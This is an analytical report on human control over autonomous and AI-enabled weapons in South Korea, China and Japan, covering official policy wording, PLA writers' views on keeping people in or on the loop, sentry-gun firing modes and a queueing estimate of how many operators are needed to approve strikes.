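Choi offers reasoning rather than data, and there is no Korean incident to test it against. The last argument is still hard to dismiss, because it only requires North Korea to believe that the AI works well, whether or not it does. On the other side, Choi argues that accurate border monitoring could reduce false alerts, and considers it too early to say whether AI favours attack or defence.

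A rule requiring human approval would do little about most of these dangers. An officer might have four minutes to approve a strike on a suspected launcher. Having that officer in the loop would satisfy the bill's clause on intervention, but four minutes is not enough to telephone anyone in Pyongyang or to ask another analyst whether the vehicle is a fuel truck. If South Korea wants human control to reduce the risk of war, it needs a rule about time as well as approval. For a pre-emptive strike, that could mean deciding in advance which kinds of evidence are never enough without a second source.

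### Who commands in wartime

If war broke out today, the American general who heads the Combined Forces Command would direct the main South Korean forces as well as the American ones. The South Korean government wants this authority back before the administration's term ends, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Fully Committed to Building an Advanced, Strong Military Trusted by the People* (2026). Choi gives 2028 as the target. A South Korean general would then lead the combined force.

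The transfer moves authority from one person to another, so by itself it neither increases nor reduces human control, but it gives the ministry another reason to buy AI. Hanwha Systems is upgrading the network the allies use to command combined operations, adding software that analyses the situation and supports the commander's decisions. The ministry hopes this will help South Korean officers lead effectively and reduce their staff's workload.

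It also raises the question of which country's rules the commander would follow. American units would remain bound by the public US directive on autonomous weapons, even under a South Korean general. South Korean units would follow orders that nobody outside the forces can read. Suppose the general is accountable for an American and a South Korean unit guarding neighbouring valleys with similar armed drones. If the radio links fail, one unit may have to ground its drones while the other lets them continue.

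Choi recommends that the two allies discuss joint safeguards and agree on shared protocols for AI in the combined command. They could begin with what each side's drones do after losing contact, since that requires no agreement on what "meaningful" or "appropriate" means. They have some time to do this, because the upgraded network is due to be operational in 2029, a year after the planned transfer. If both dates hold, the first South Korean commander would take over before most of the new software arrives.

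## How Chinese military thought divides command between people and machines

China's military, the PLA, is as secretive as South Korea's forces about its orders on when a machine may fire, but Chinese military writers have argued in print for years about the theory behind such orders. Most want people to keep firm command over whether to fight, for what purpose and within what limits, while machines do a growing share of the fighting, with much looser supervision near the target. China's government says more vaguely that people must lead and that weapons must stay under human control, and most of the writers' schemes could fit that description.

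### The official wording in two languages

The Chinese foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) is still the most detailed statement. The ministry calls on countries to keep relevant weapons "under human control" and adds that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". It also calls for trained operators, a way to hold people accountable, and "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life, suited to the weapon and the combat environment.

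Suspension is the demand that an engineer could test most easily, by checking whether anyone can stop the weapon. But the ministry asks only for efforts, so a force that built a good radio link and lost it to jamming could claim to have complied. The ministry also phrased the whole paper as advice to all countries and described no rule that the PLA follows.

The government returned to the subject in its arms control white paper of 27 November 2025. According to Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, it was the first to devote a chapter to emerging fields such as outer space, cyberspace and AI. In the English text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government says "human primacy must be upheld" and people must take "the ultimate responsibility". It also says relevant weapons must be under human control "to prevent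 unauthorized actions". The government does not repeat the demand for suspension, but it cites the 2021 paper as its own proposal, so it has presumably not dropped the idea.

The phrase about unauthorised actions suggests a concern with obedience, because an attack on the wrong ship is still authorised if an officer ordered it. A separate sentence covers the protection of civilians by requiring military AI to comply with international humanitarian law.

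On 10 March 2026 a military spokesman at the National People's Congress named "intelligentized" development as a defence budget priority for the first time, according to Guo's *国防支出首提“智能化”* (2026). The following day the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, called for human primacy in military AI. He was answering a question about American forces, which reportedly wanted unrestricted use of companies' AI and had used such tools extensively against Venezuela and Iran. He objected to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" (过度影响战争决策) and to giving algorithms power over life and death. The word "excessively" leaves room for AI to have considerable influence on those decisions.

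Three Chinese expressions recur in these statements, and they differ in strength:

- 由人主导, officially translated as "human primacy", literally means that people take the leading role. The word 主导 is loose. In Guo's article the commentator Zhang Junshe uses it of the PLA's modernisation, in which information technology "leads", mechanisation is the foundation and AI the direction. To lead in this sense is to set the course, and it does not imply approving every step.
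- 处于人类控制之下 means "under human control". China's Ministry of National Defense (2023), in *共同规范发展人工智能军事应用*, strengthened it with 永远, "always".
- 最终责任主体 is the party that bears final responsibility. The phrase requires some person to answer for the result, without identifying that person or what they must have known.

The second and third expressions appear together in China's April 2025 submission to the United Nations, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, which words control slightly differently, as 由人控制. In most of these texts, the government calls for control only over "relevant" weapons (有关 or 相关), and it does not say which weapons those are.

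Jiang Bin's statement of March 2026 is stronger in English than in Chinese. The Chinese text, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (China's Ministry of National Defense, 2026), says only that people must take the leading role. The English version adds that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", and Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) put that clause in its opening sentence. The difference probably reflects a translator's habit rather than a hidden policy, since the ministry had used the stronger wording in Chinese in 2023. Still, it would be inaccurate to quote the English sentence as the ministry's Chinese position in 2026.

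### A theory of who commands

Chinese military writers divide the history of warfare into stages and place AI in the last one. In mechanised war, machines replaced muscle. In "informatized" war, from the 1990s, networks connected ships, aircraft and sensors, and the side that knew more had the advantage. In the next stage, intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), software takes over some of the thinking. According to *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the American research organisation CNA, information systems assist people, whereas AI performs functions that people used to. The study quotes three Chinese writers who in 2019 defined the aim as using AI to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence".

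China's leaders have mostly told the PLA to adopt intelligent technology faster. In October 2017 Xi Jinping called for the forces to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligentized warfare was beginning to appear, as Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research (2024) notes in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*. At the 2022 Party Congress, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". None of these statements settles whether people or machines give the orders. After the congress, the navy's newspaper ran a series explaining Xi's call to its personnel. One article in the series, Zhang (2024), *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, covers the technology's limits as well as its uses.

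Chinese writers are also often describing a force they expect to have in future. Zhang Junshe said in March 2026 that the PLA had basically completed mechanisation and made important progress with information technology, but had only just started on intelligentization. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) warned that it was difficult to evaluate the sophistication of Chinese weapons "described or advertised" as autonomous or intelligentized.

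Chinese military writers usually describe command decisions with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the American air force officer John Boyd devised to explain why the faster side wins. Which parts of the loop they leave to people usually depends on the level of war.

In a hypothetical operation, Chinese forces are ordered to close a strait to enemy warships. At the strategic level, national leaders decide whether to begin, what would count as success and when to stop. At the next level down, which the PLA calls the campaign level, a headquarters chooses the areas, the forces and the kinds of target, while software analyses the situation and drafts plans for several contingencies. At the tactical level, machines perform most of the tasks, within the aim and rules that people have set. Uncrewed boats and aircraft find the ships, divide the targets among themselves, attack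 and report the damage.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that the writers they surveyed generally assume people will decide when to start combat, develop the plans and decide when to disengage. The writers do not agree on how far down the command structure people should control autonomous weapons directly.

Civilian scholars have given a reason why human control weakens at lower levels of command. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, argue that AI encourages networks without a fixed centre at the campaign and tactical levels. Such a force is more flexible and harder to destroy, because its units can regroup when one is hit. It is also harder to supervise, because an officer may no longer be able to follow every decision through a single command post. Jia and Wang are otherwise more cautious than many of the military writers. They describe AI as a tool that processes data by explicit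 rules, and expect informatized war with smarter units rather than a wholly new kind of war.

Dividing command by level has a weakness that better software would not fix, because a tactical act can have strategic results. Some writers in the CNA study want autonomous weapons to move secretly to deep water near important chokepoints and wait there to attack by surprise. If one of these weapons mistook a passing destroyer for its target in peacetime, its attack could start a war, a decision that all these writers reserve for national leaders. A rule that relaxes human supervision at the tactical level would therefore need an exception requiring someone senior to approve any attack that might open hostilities.

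### In, on and out of the loop in Chinese

The Chinese terms for a person in, on and outside the loop are 人在回路中, 人在回路上 and 人在回路外, which differ only in the last character. Some writers use 环 (ring) instead of 回路 (circuit), with the same meaning. The short form 人在回路 drops the last character, so a reader cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the person approves each attack or only watches.

Specialists still treat the vocabulary of military AI as unfinished. Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy titled their list of terms in Chinese and English *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (CISS, 2024). In *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023) report that countries disagree about the technical, operational and decision-making aspects of human control and have formed rival coalitions around the term.

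The writers cited in the CNA study seldom place themselves in these categories, so one has to infer their positions from the jobs they give to people.

Li Xu comes closest to requiring a person in the loop. In an October 2019 article on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Li argues that "commanders at all levels" must personally make decisions and issue combat orders, and that giving machines total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". Yet Li also accepts that autonomous systems may eventually not need human control, and would leave people to choose when and how to use them. Li's position would require a human to order a weapon into action, but not necessarily to approve each shot.

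Others give people a more distant role, which could amount to being on the loop. Wei Dong and Kai Gao, writing in *China Defense News* in June 2019, left people to deploy the forces, choose targets, assign missions and define success. The weapons would then reconnoitre, strike and assess the damage by themselves. In August 2019 He Lei, a *PLA Daily* contributor, put people behind the scenes, mainly as commanders and staff officers. Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei, writing in the same newspaper in January 2020, limited human influence over the weapons to their software, data and goals. As the study summarises them, none of the three schemes covers a lost radio link, which would put people out of the loop in each.

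Li Minghai is the most explicit advocate of removing people from command. In January 2019 he pointed to the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. He concluded that neural networks able to improve themselves and make strategic decisions would take people "out of the loop". He expected people to support the decisions of machines, reversing their present roles. In December 2019 Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen similarly gave "higher-level AI" sole responsibility for coordinating operations, controlling the pace of battle and making decisions.

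Go is a poor comparison for command in war. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and the program can play itself millions of times and learn from an undisputed result. A commander closing a strait does not know where all the enemy's ships are and cannot replay the war to find out whether sinking one of them was a mistake. AlphaGo is reasonable evidence that software can surprise experts within fixed rules, which may matter a lot for tactics, but it is much weaker evidence that software can decide a war's aims.

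### The evidence of 52 articles

Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched Chinese media for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" from Xi's speech of 18 October 2017 to 1 December 2020. They found 52 articles in six outlets tied to the Party, the state or the army, and sorted them by theme. The *PLA Daily* published 69 per cent of them. Authors at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's top military research institute, wrote more than a quarter of the articles, which gives the sample more weight than ordinary newspaper comment.

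Cooperation between people and machines was one of the most common themes, appearing in 34 of the 52 articles. Most writers imagined a mixed system in which people remain dominant. A minority expected machines eventually to replace people completely, because war would become too fast and complicated for people to manage. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of intelligent warfare and would probably need one before it could develop a doctrine.

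The majority and minority overlap. The study cites six articles in its passage on a transition to full autonomy, and five of them also appear in its footnotes for the opposite view, that machines cannot replace people or will only support them. Li Minghai's article, one of the five, is cited both for human creativity and for people leaving the loop. These authors may be contradicting themselves, but it seems more likely that they think people matter most in war as a whole and machines will run the fighting.

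In a June 2020 article cited in the study, Wang and Zuo call human control of AI "the core of intelligent operations" and a requirement of the ethics of war. They mean that people make the weapons, plan operations, employ the weapons and devise tactics, but may play no direct part in the combat that follows. English readers who saw only the first statement would think Wang and Zuo supported close supervision.

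One of the strictest positions in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's study cannot be traced. They report an article in which people control autonomous weapons through the whole OODA loop, but their footnote cites a 1998 book chapter about Chinese migrants. This must be a mistake, presumably for a work by another author called Wang. It does not affect the study's general finding, but it removes one of the few clear examples of a writer who wants people involved at every step.

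The study gives further reasons for caution. The outlets are newspapers, not research journals, so their writers skim over technical problems, and what they describe may not match what the PLA is building. A few articles, for example, discuss injecting thoughts into an enemy's brain. The search terms probably favoured enthusiasts, since officers who think the idea overblown have less reason to write about it. The sample also ends in 2020, before large language models became useful to military staffs and before the wars in Ukraine and Iran. It is good evidence of which arguments the PLA allowed in public at that time, but it doesn't show which of them prevailed.

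Gerald Mako reads China's diplomatic papers as more compatible with on-the-loop human supervision than with human approval of each attack, and the newspaper articles fit that reading fairly well. The two sources are at least partly independent, because diplomats wrote the papers for foreigners, while officers wrote the articles for each other.

### People decide wars, and the Party commands the army

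Two old doctrines ought to make the PLA reluctant to delegate to machines. Mao Zedong taught in 1938 that weapons are important in war but people are decisive. The PLA also belongs to the Communist Party, not the state. The Party controls it through political commissars, who serve beside commanders, and Party committees, which make major decisions collectively.

Mao's teaching still influences Chinese military thought. Some of the writers in the CNA study cite their Marxist and Maoist training when they call people the "decisive factor", and the government repeated the idea in its 2025 white paper, writing that people "rather than weapons" should decide the outcome of a war. One writer argues that machines cannot imitate the flexible tactics that let the PLA beat stronger armies in the past. Another adds heroism and "indestructible political beliefs" to the things machines cannot imitate.

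The doctrine only weakly limits delegation, though, because it concerns what wins wars and barely addresses who approves an attack. Its defenders often argue that it is satisfied because people will still invent, build and manage the machines. By that argument, a boat that chose all its own targets would not undermine the human factor, because people designed it.

The machines' weaknesses are a stronger argument for keeping people in command. Chinese writers worry that AI copes badly with corrupted data and with situations it was not built for, and they expect armies to attack each other's algorithms. Dong Jianmin cites a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria around the start of 2018, in which the defenders used electronic warfare to take control of six of the thirteen drones. The incident could support closer human supervision in case the machines are deceived, but it could equally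 support cutting the radio link and letting the drones fly alone, because an enemy can use the link to take control.

Party command looks like a stronger limit. The Party insists on collective decisions and on a commissar beside the commander, so it should dislike a weapon that acts before either officer knows about it. The white paper's concern with unauthorised actions fits this. Pollpeter and Kerrigan add that AI could reduce the value of political indoctrination, which the PLA has long regarded as an advantage over its opponents. An uncrewed missile boat, for example, has nobody aboard to indoctrinate, which gives the officials who run political work a reason to be wary of such weapons.

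There is less direct evidence than one might expect that Party command is a reason for keeping humans in control. Pollpeter and Kerrigan list three main arguments for human control: people must create and manage the machines, war is a conflict between people, and machines lack human ingenuity. Party command is not among them. The authors may have thought the Party's authority too obvious to mention, or they may not have seen AI as a threat to it.

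Delegating to a machine takes authority away from the officer on the spot, but not necessarily from the Party. If a central headquarters writes the rules, trains the software and chooses the data, an autonomous boat may carry out the leadership's wishes more reliably than a captain, who has a career to protect and could defect. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences already want the PLA to standardise and centralise its military databases, which would make this kind of control easier. However, the loose networks that Jia and Wang describe would make a force's behaviour harder to predict from the centre, which would weaken the leadership's command of it.

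So Party control probably limits who may change the rules, start a war or release particular weapons, but these sources don't support the claim that it requires a person to make every decision to fire.

### Speed, and doubts about officers

Chinese writers agree far more about speed. Those in the CNA study expect AI to accelerate the whole OODA loop and cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds. Jia and Wang expect the same acceleration but don't predict decisions in nanoseconds. Some of the military writers think this speed favours whoever strikes first, and one calls the ability to strike first an "eternal winning mechanism".

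They no doubt believe this, but the need for speed justifies less delegation than they think. It is a good reason to automate defence against missiles, but a poor reason to let software choose which ships to attack. A missile flying just below the speed of sound takes about 100 seconds to cover 30 kilometres. An officer who takes 20 seconds to approve an interceptor uses a fifth of that time, which is a serious loss if several missiles are coming. Cutting the computer's processing time from one second to one millisecond would save almost nothing by comparison. If the target is a warship that will spend the next two hours in the strait, the officer's 20 seconds hardly matter.

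Writers who stress speed could reply that the whole battle will speed up, so a side that pauses before each attack will fall behind even if each pause makes little difference by itself. This is plausible with hundreds of engagements an hour, because one officer cannot give 20 seconds to each. But the remedy might be more officers, fewer simultaneous attacks or narrower limits set in advance, and a force has to choose among these however fast its computers are.

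Another argument for delegation rests on the PLA's low opinion of its own officers. Since the mid-2010s, Chinese military media have complained of "five incapables" (五个不会): officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. A leadership that believes this might well prefer software, since AI that assessed the situation and proposed a plan would help with at least the first and third failings.

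The CNA study found nothing to support this explanation. None of the 52 articles proposed using AI to make up for deficiencies of this kind. This is some evidence against the idea, since the army's newspapers have printed the complaint itself and censors evidently allow the subject. It is not conclusive, because an author might hesitate to tell officers that a program should replace their judgement, and planners may discuss in private what they leave out of the *PLA Daily*.

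The explanation also has a logical problem. An officer who cannot judge a situation will also be bad at judging a machine's proposal. If the PLA gave such officers AI and kept them as supervisors, they would tend to approve whatever it proposed. If the PLA removed them, it would depend on machines that its own authors call inflexible. Distrust of officers is therefore at least as good a reason to train them, or to move decisions to better officers at a higher headquarters, as it is to use autonomous weapons.

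### Who may approve an attack

Any rule on who must authorise an autonomous attack would belong in the PLA's classified combat regulations. Outsiders cannot tell whether that authority lies with a ship's captain, a theatre commander or the Central Military Commission, or whether the answer changes once war begins. They also do not know whether commanders may approve attacks in advance for a whole area, or what a weapon must do if it loses contact.

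The government's promises abroad do not fill the gap. In its white paper, it cited the "necessity to establish" a quality control system and a mechanism for responding to risks, but described neither. It also said that China was strengthening education in AI-related military ethics. This may teach officers to hesitate, but it does not give them the power to refuse.

Two very different sets of orders would satisfy everything the Chinese government has published. Under one, the officer in charge of a patrol of uncrewed boats in the strait must look at each target and approve each attack, and the boats return to port if they lose contact. Under the other, a headquarters 800 kilometres away approves the sinking of all enemy warships in the strait for 48 hours, and the boats carry on if jamming cuts their links despite every effort by their crews ashore to keep them open. In both cases people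 set the aim, wrote the rules and bear the final responsibility, so China's diplomats could describe either as human primacy.

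## Who gives permission to fire in uncrewed weapons

Two South Korean sentry guns, the Super aEgis II and an older one from Samsung, are the best-documented cases in the three countries of what an operator has to do before an uncrewed weapon fires. The firm DODAAM sells the Super aEgis II openly. Its owner can set it to fire only when a person approves each shot, to fire by itself while a person watches, or to fire by itself with nobody watching. Much less is public about the drones, boats and ground vehicles that the three forces want now, and the PLA keeps its orders on approving attacks secret. These newer weapons will also be harder to supervise, because there will be more of them and most will depend on radio.

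### The operator of a sentry gun

In *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), SIPRI found only three models of sentry gun in the world: Samsung's SGR-A1 (2006), an Israeli gun (2007) and the Super aEgis II (2010). All three watch an area with ordinary and infrared cameras and recognise people mainly by their heat and movement. The Super aEgis II can supposedly lock on to a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km at night.

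Neither Korean gun can tell a soldier from a civilian. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, but someone carrying a wounded friend can't raise their arms. DODAAM's engineers claim that the Super aEgis II can detect explosives under someone's clothes. In 2015 they hoped it would be able to identify enemies by their uniforms within a decade.

When the SGR-A1 detects someone, it alerts an operator, who takes control. The operator looks through the gun's camera, speaks to the intruder over its audio equipment, and decides whether to shoot. According to SIPRI, each gun reportedly needs at least two people, an operator and a commander. Presumably the commander gives permission and the operator fires.

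The Super aEgis II completes more steps before it involves an operator. *Killer robots soldiers that never sleep* (2016), a repost of a BBC article from the previous year, describes a demonstration in Daejeon. The software drew a square around a moving vehicle, the gun turned to follow it, and a loudspeaker ordered the vehicle to turn back. To fire, the operator would have had to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a separate manual command. The password keeps unauthorised people from using the weapon, and the manual command approves the shot. Neither step requires the operator to study the target, so someone who had entered the password at the start of a shift could approve a shot in a second.

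DODAAM added these steps because its customers wanted them. Its first version fired automatically. Jungsuk Park, one of its engineers, told the BBC that every customer had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun would make a mistake. The company then built in the three modes and said that all its users had chosen the one that requires approval. This claim comes from the seller and is more than ten years old. A less reliable account in StrategyPage (2020) said it was unclear whether the gun had ever hit anyone in automatic mode, and that DODAAM can change most of the safety features if a customer asks. Park also suggested that buyers could have the safeguards removed, saying the company would advise against it but "we develop to customer specification".

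Human approval is therefore a setting on the Super aEgis II, and an owner who requires it today may later turn it off. Inspecting the hardware would reveal little about how a unit uses the gun. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* reproduces a specification that lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety", which accurately describes the product but doesn't show which setting any particular airfield uses. The setting also determines whether the gun counts as an autonomous weapon.

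### The dispute over the SGR-A1

Journalists and researchers have argued for years about whether Samsung's SGR-A1 sentry gun could fire by itself. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) collects the evidence on both sides. Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's design team, said in 2007 that a human, not the robot, "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting. Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make it. A report for the US Office of Naval Research, a well-known roboticist and several news organisations also said the gun had an automatic mode. Samsung denied this. The company said in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire".

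Velez-Green concludes that outsiders cannot be sure whether the gun had an automatic mode, and that neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to one after so much bad publicity. That is a fair reason to disregard the company's denials, but it is not evidence that they were false. Yoo's "should" is a weak basis for an inference, since an engineer explaining a design rule would use the same word. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against such weapons and had every reason to mention an automatic mode, described the robot as firing "if a human grants the command". The evidence better supports the view that soldiers used the gun with a person in the loop, whether or not its software allowed automatic fire.

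Accounts also conflict about where the guns were deployed. SIPRI reported that South Korea never fielded either model in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the buffer between the two Koreas, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there. The army tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq before retiring it. But Gizmodo reported in *South Korea's DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* that Seoul had just stationed a robot in the zone as a trial, with a gun and a grenade launcher that people controlled from a remote command centre. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several SGR-A1s were reportedly operational in the DMZ. DODAAM reportedly tested its own gun there too.

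SIPRI's statement relies on a rule that the army may not always have followed, and the press reports may have used "DMZ" loosely for the fortified strip beside it. The most likely explanation is that the army held trials in or near the zone and no lasting deployment followed. The Super aEgis II's use abroad is better documented. SIPRI lists Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as reported users, and DODAAM told the BBC that it had sold more than 30, including guns for three Emirati air bases.

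Velez-Green thinks South Korea would be safer with a gun that fires by itself under supervision. The border is about 250 km long, Seoul is only 35 miles south of it, and the defenders must hold until reinforcements arrive. If operators must approve all fire, attackers who come in waves or at several points at once could overwhelm them. A gun that fires without approval is harder to overrun, so North Korea would be less likely to attack. He considers the danger to civilians small because hardly any can enter the zone and an operator can switch off a gun that picks the wrong target, though he concedes that this would come too late for the first people it hit.

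The argument about waves of attackers is sound for an invasion. On an ordinary night the intruder is one person, perhaps a North Korean soldier who wants to defect, and the defenders lose almost nothing by taking a few seconds to check the camera picture. South Korea could get most of the deterrence by requiring approval to fire in peacetime and letting a commander change the mode once an attack begins, as a ship's crew does with the Phalanx. Permission to fire would then depend largely on who may change the mode, how quickly they can do it, and what evidence of an invasion they need.

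### South Korea's stages of autonomy

The army's newer plans go well beyond fixed guns. In September 2022, South Korea's Ministry of National Defense outlined a programme called Defense Innovation 4.0, in a paper of the same name (*국방혁신 4.0*), to rebuild the forces around AI and uncrewed systems. The main reason was demographic. The ministry expected the number of 20-year-old men to fall from 290,000 in 2021 to 135,000 in 2040, which would leave standing forces of 350,000 to 365,000 under the current conscription system. It also wrote that people are ultimately the agents of war, but it did not base any rule about firing on this.

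The programme includes manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed units and uncrewed machines operate as one force. In *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology*, the ministry set out three stages for it: remote control, then trials of automation, and finally wider use of semi-automatic systems and the "realization" of full automation. Pilot units in each service test the equipment before other units receive it. The outline gives no years for the stages.

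Baek and Bae (2023), researchers at the Korea National Defense University, write in *A Study on Force Development of "AI-based Integrated Manned & Unmanned Combat"* that the ministry announced the basic plan in March 2023. Based on the technology, they estimate that operators would intervene in missions until about 2028 and supervise them until about 2038, after which uncrewed systems could carry out missions without an operator. This is a forecast of what engineers can build, and the ministry may permit less.

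Baek and Bae also reproduce the four levels into which the ministry sorts uncrewed systems:

| Level | What the person does | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steers and controls it | Obeys the controls; AI only recognises objects | Border surveillance system |
| Human participation | Plans the route and selects what to control | Follows a programmed plan | MQ-9 Reaper drone |
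| Human supervision | Assigns the mission, plans and supervises | Analyses information and acts with human approval | "Loyal wingman" aircraft |
| Full autonomy | Assigns the mission and supervises if necessary | Plans and performs a series of tasks | Future underwater mine clearance |

English readers could easily take "supervision", the third level, to mean a person on the loop, but the ministry has the machine act with a person's approval, which sounds like a person in the loop. Which term fits depends on what the person approves. If a pilot approves a plan to attack a radar site and the wingman then chooses the moment and the aim point, one approval may cover several shots. The ministry built the scale around steering and control, so the scale does not specify what an approval covers. "Full autonomy" does not have to mean killing without permission either, since the ministry's example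 is a machine that clears mines.

In practice South Korea is still mostly at the first stage, with trials of the second. Choi reports that front-line units such as the 22nd Infantry Division use AI to analyse surveillance footage. The army created a brigade to test manned-unmanned operations (Grevatt, *RoK Army sets up 'Army Tiger Demonstration Brigade' to lead AI integration*). By April 2026 it was experimenting with four-legged robots and an uncrewed ground vehicle, according to *Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* (Hwang, 2026). In February the army held its first live exercise with an engineering vehicle that can run without a crew. *South Korea deploys new unmanned K-CEV combat engineering vehicle* (Army Recognition, 2026) lists its equipment as AI that detects targets, reconnaissance drones and a remote weapon station. The term "remote weapon station" suggests that a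 person fires the gun from a distance.

The stated roles of several other projects do not include firing weapons. DAPA has chosen a Hanwha ground vehicle for logistics, reconnaissance and casualty evacuation, according to OECD's *South Korea Selects Hanwha Aerospace for Military AI Unmanned Ground Vehicle Project*. MLex's *South Korean Army, Hyundai Motor to jointly develop physical AI defense systems* (2026) reports that the army and Hyundai agreed in August 2026 to develop robots for surveillance, reconnaissance, sustainment and logistics.

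South Korean companies are developing armed machines, though. Hanwha plans a family of heavy autonomous fighting vehicles between 2026 and 2031, some for direct fire and some for indirect. Korea Aerospace Industries is developing an AI pilot that finds targets and proposes responses, and expects to pair its KF-21 fighter with uncrewed aircraft after 2030. The defence ministry now groups much of this work under the label "defence AX", for AI transformation. It is less clear whether the three stages of 2022 are still official policy, but the direction has hardly changed. *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation* (Kim, 2026) reports that one of the 20 projects the ministry was launching in August 2026 is a single command system for different types of drone. Such a system would make it easier for one person to command many machines.

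### What a parade can show

China displayed its uncrewed weapons in September 2025, at the parade for the anniversary of victory in the Second World War. They included ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and jets designed to fly beside piloted aircraft. QOSHE's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a copy of a *Foreign Affairs* article, discusses the parade along with a better source, Georgetown University researchers' examination of thousands of the PLA's public requests to companies and institutes for technology over the previous three years.

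In these requests, the PLA has asked for large numbers of small, cheap drones and for hardware and software for robot dogs and humanoid robots, often on short schedules. According to the researchers, it is also developing swarms that can identify and track an enemy and coordinate their attacks. They conclude that the PLA "is delivering", but accept that Chinese state media may exaggerate what the weapons can do. This conclusion is a judgement, since a request shows only that an office wanted something, and a prototype may follow years later or never.

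None of this evidence shows what a Chinese operator must do before a drone fires, and the researchers cite no order or console that would. A robot vehicle on parade looks the same whether or not its gun needs a soldier's command to fire. A weapon's capability also does not establish how militaries use it. The makers of the Super aEgis II advertised automatic fire but say every customer declined it. PLA units might also decline to let their swarms fire automatically, if only to protect their own drones. The researchers mention that drones that choose their own targets may destroy each other.

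Which kinds of control are practical depends partly on the type of machine. A jet that accompanies a piloted aircraft has an officer nearby who could approve its shots over a short radio link. A swarm that divides targets among its members is harder to control, because the other members may have rearranged themselves by the time an operator has looked at one attack. An underwater drone is the hardest, because radio barely penetrates seawater and a submerged drone cannot easily send a picture to headquarters and wait for an answer. It has to surface to get permission or receive it before leaving port. Chinese military writers who would leave tactics to machines would find underwater weapons the easiest to justify, but the Chinese government's wish that people be able to suspend weapons "at any time" is also least realistic underwater.

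### Japan's coast

Most of Japan's uncrewed weapons are still on order. Besides the combat-support vessel, Japan's Ministry of Defense has listed three example projects that use AI: a long-endurance underwater vehicle (fiscal 2019 to 2024), software for aerial drones (2022 to 2027) and a group of ground vehicles (2025 to 2027). A diagram shows the ground vehicles keeping watch, carrying supplies and patients, and destroying enemy uncrewed vehicles. Weapons are easiest to trust to fire without human permission when they shoot only at other machines and no people are near the target.

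The layered coastal defence planned for fiscal 2027 is a bigger step, because it would be used against a landing force with many people in it. El Balad, an Egyptian news site, reported at the start of September 2026 that the ministry had requested a record 8.89 trillion yen (about $55 billion) for the same year, and that its plans also included developing low-cost attack drones and bringing AI into the command structure. Prime Minister Takaichi told senior commanders that week that Japan had to introduce AI and uncrewed systems faster because they develop at a completely different pace from conventional equipment.

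The ministry's general rules do not require a person to authorise each shot, and the Defence AI Vision describes a person on the loop. The reviewers who screen new projects could still require human approval for a particular drone.

Making uncrewed aircraft low-cost may weaken the operator's control over firing. An operator can judge a target only with a decent camera and a radio link that survives interference, and both add to the price of an aircraft that the force expects to lose. If designers save money on them, the operator may still authorize each shot, but with less information about the target.

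### How many weapons one person can supervise

Giving permission to fire also takes time, which limits how many weapons one person can control. If requests to fire arrive at an average rate of λ per second and an operator needs r seconds to review each one, they create an average of λ × r seconds of work every second. One operator can do one second of work per second, so the force needs at least λ × r operators.

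In an example with illustrative figures, sixty drones fly over a stretch of coast, and each finds something to attack every ten minutes. Together they send six requests a minute, so the request rate λ is 0.1 per second. If the review time r is 30 seconds, λ × r is 3, and the force needs three operators. A single operator can review only two of the six requests each minute. The other four wait if a human is in the loop, but if a human is on the loop, the drones fire without review.

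Three operators are a bare minimum. They would have no spare time, and requests tend to come in bunches, for example when a group of landing craft appears. In a standard queueing model, requests arrive at random and review times vary widely around an average of 30 seconds (following an exponential distribution). With four operators, about half the requests would still have to wait, and the average delay across all requests would be 15 seconds. With five, about a quarter would wait, and the average delay would be less than four seconds.

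| Operators | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four more requests a minute than anyone can review | Four attacks a minute that nobody has reviewed |
| 2 | Two more a minute than they can review | Two unreviewed attacks a minute |
| 3 | Enough on average, but queues keep forming | Unreviewed attacks whenever requests bunch |
| 4 | About half the requests wait, 15 seconds on average overall | Some unreviewed attacks if the drones won't wait that long |

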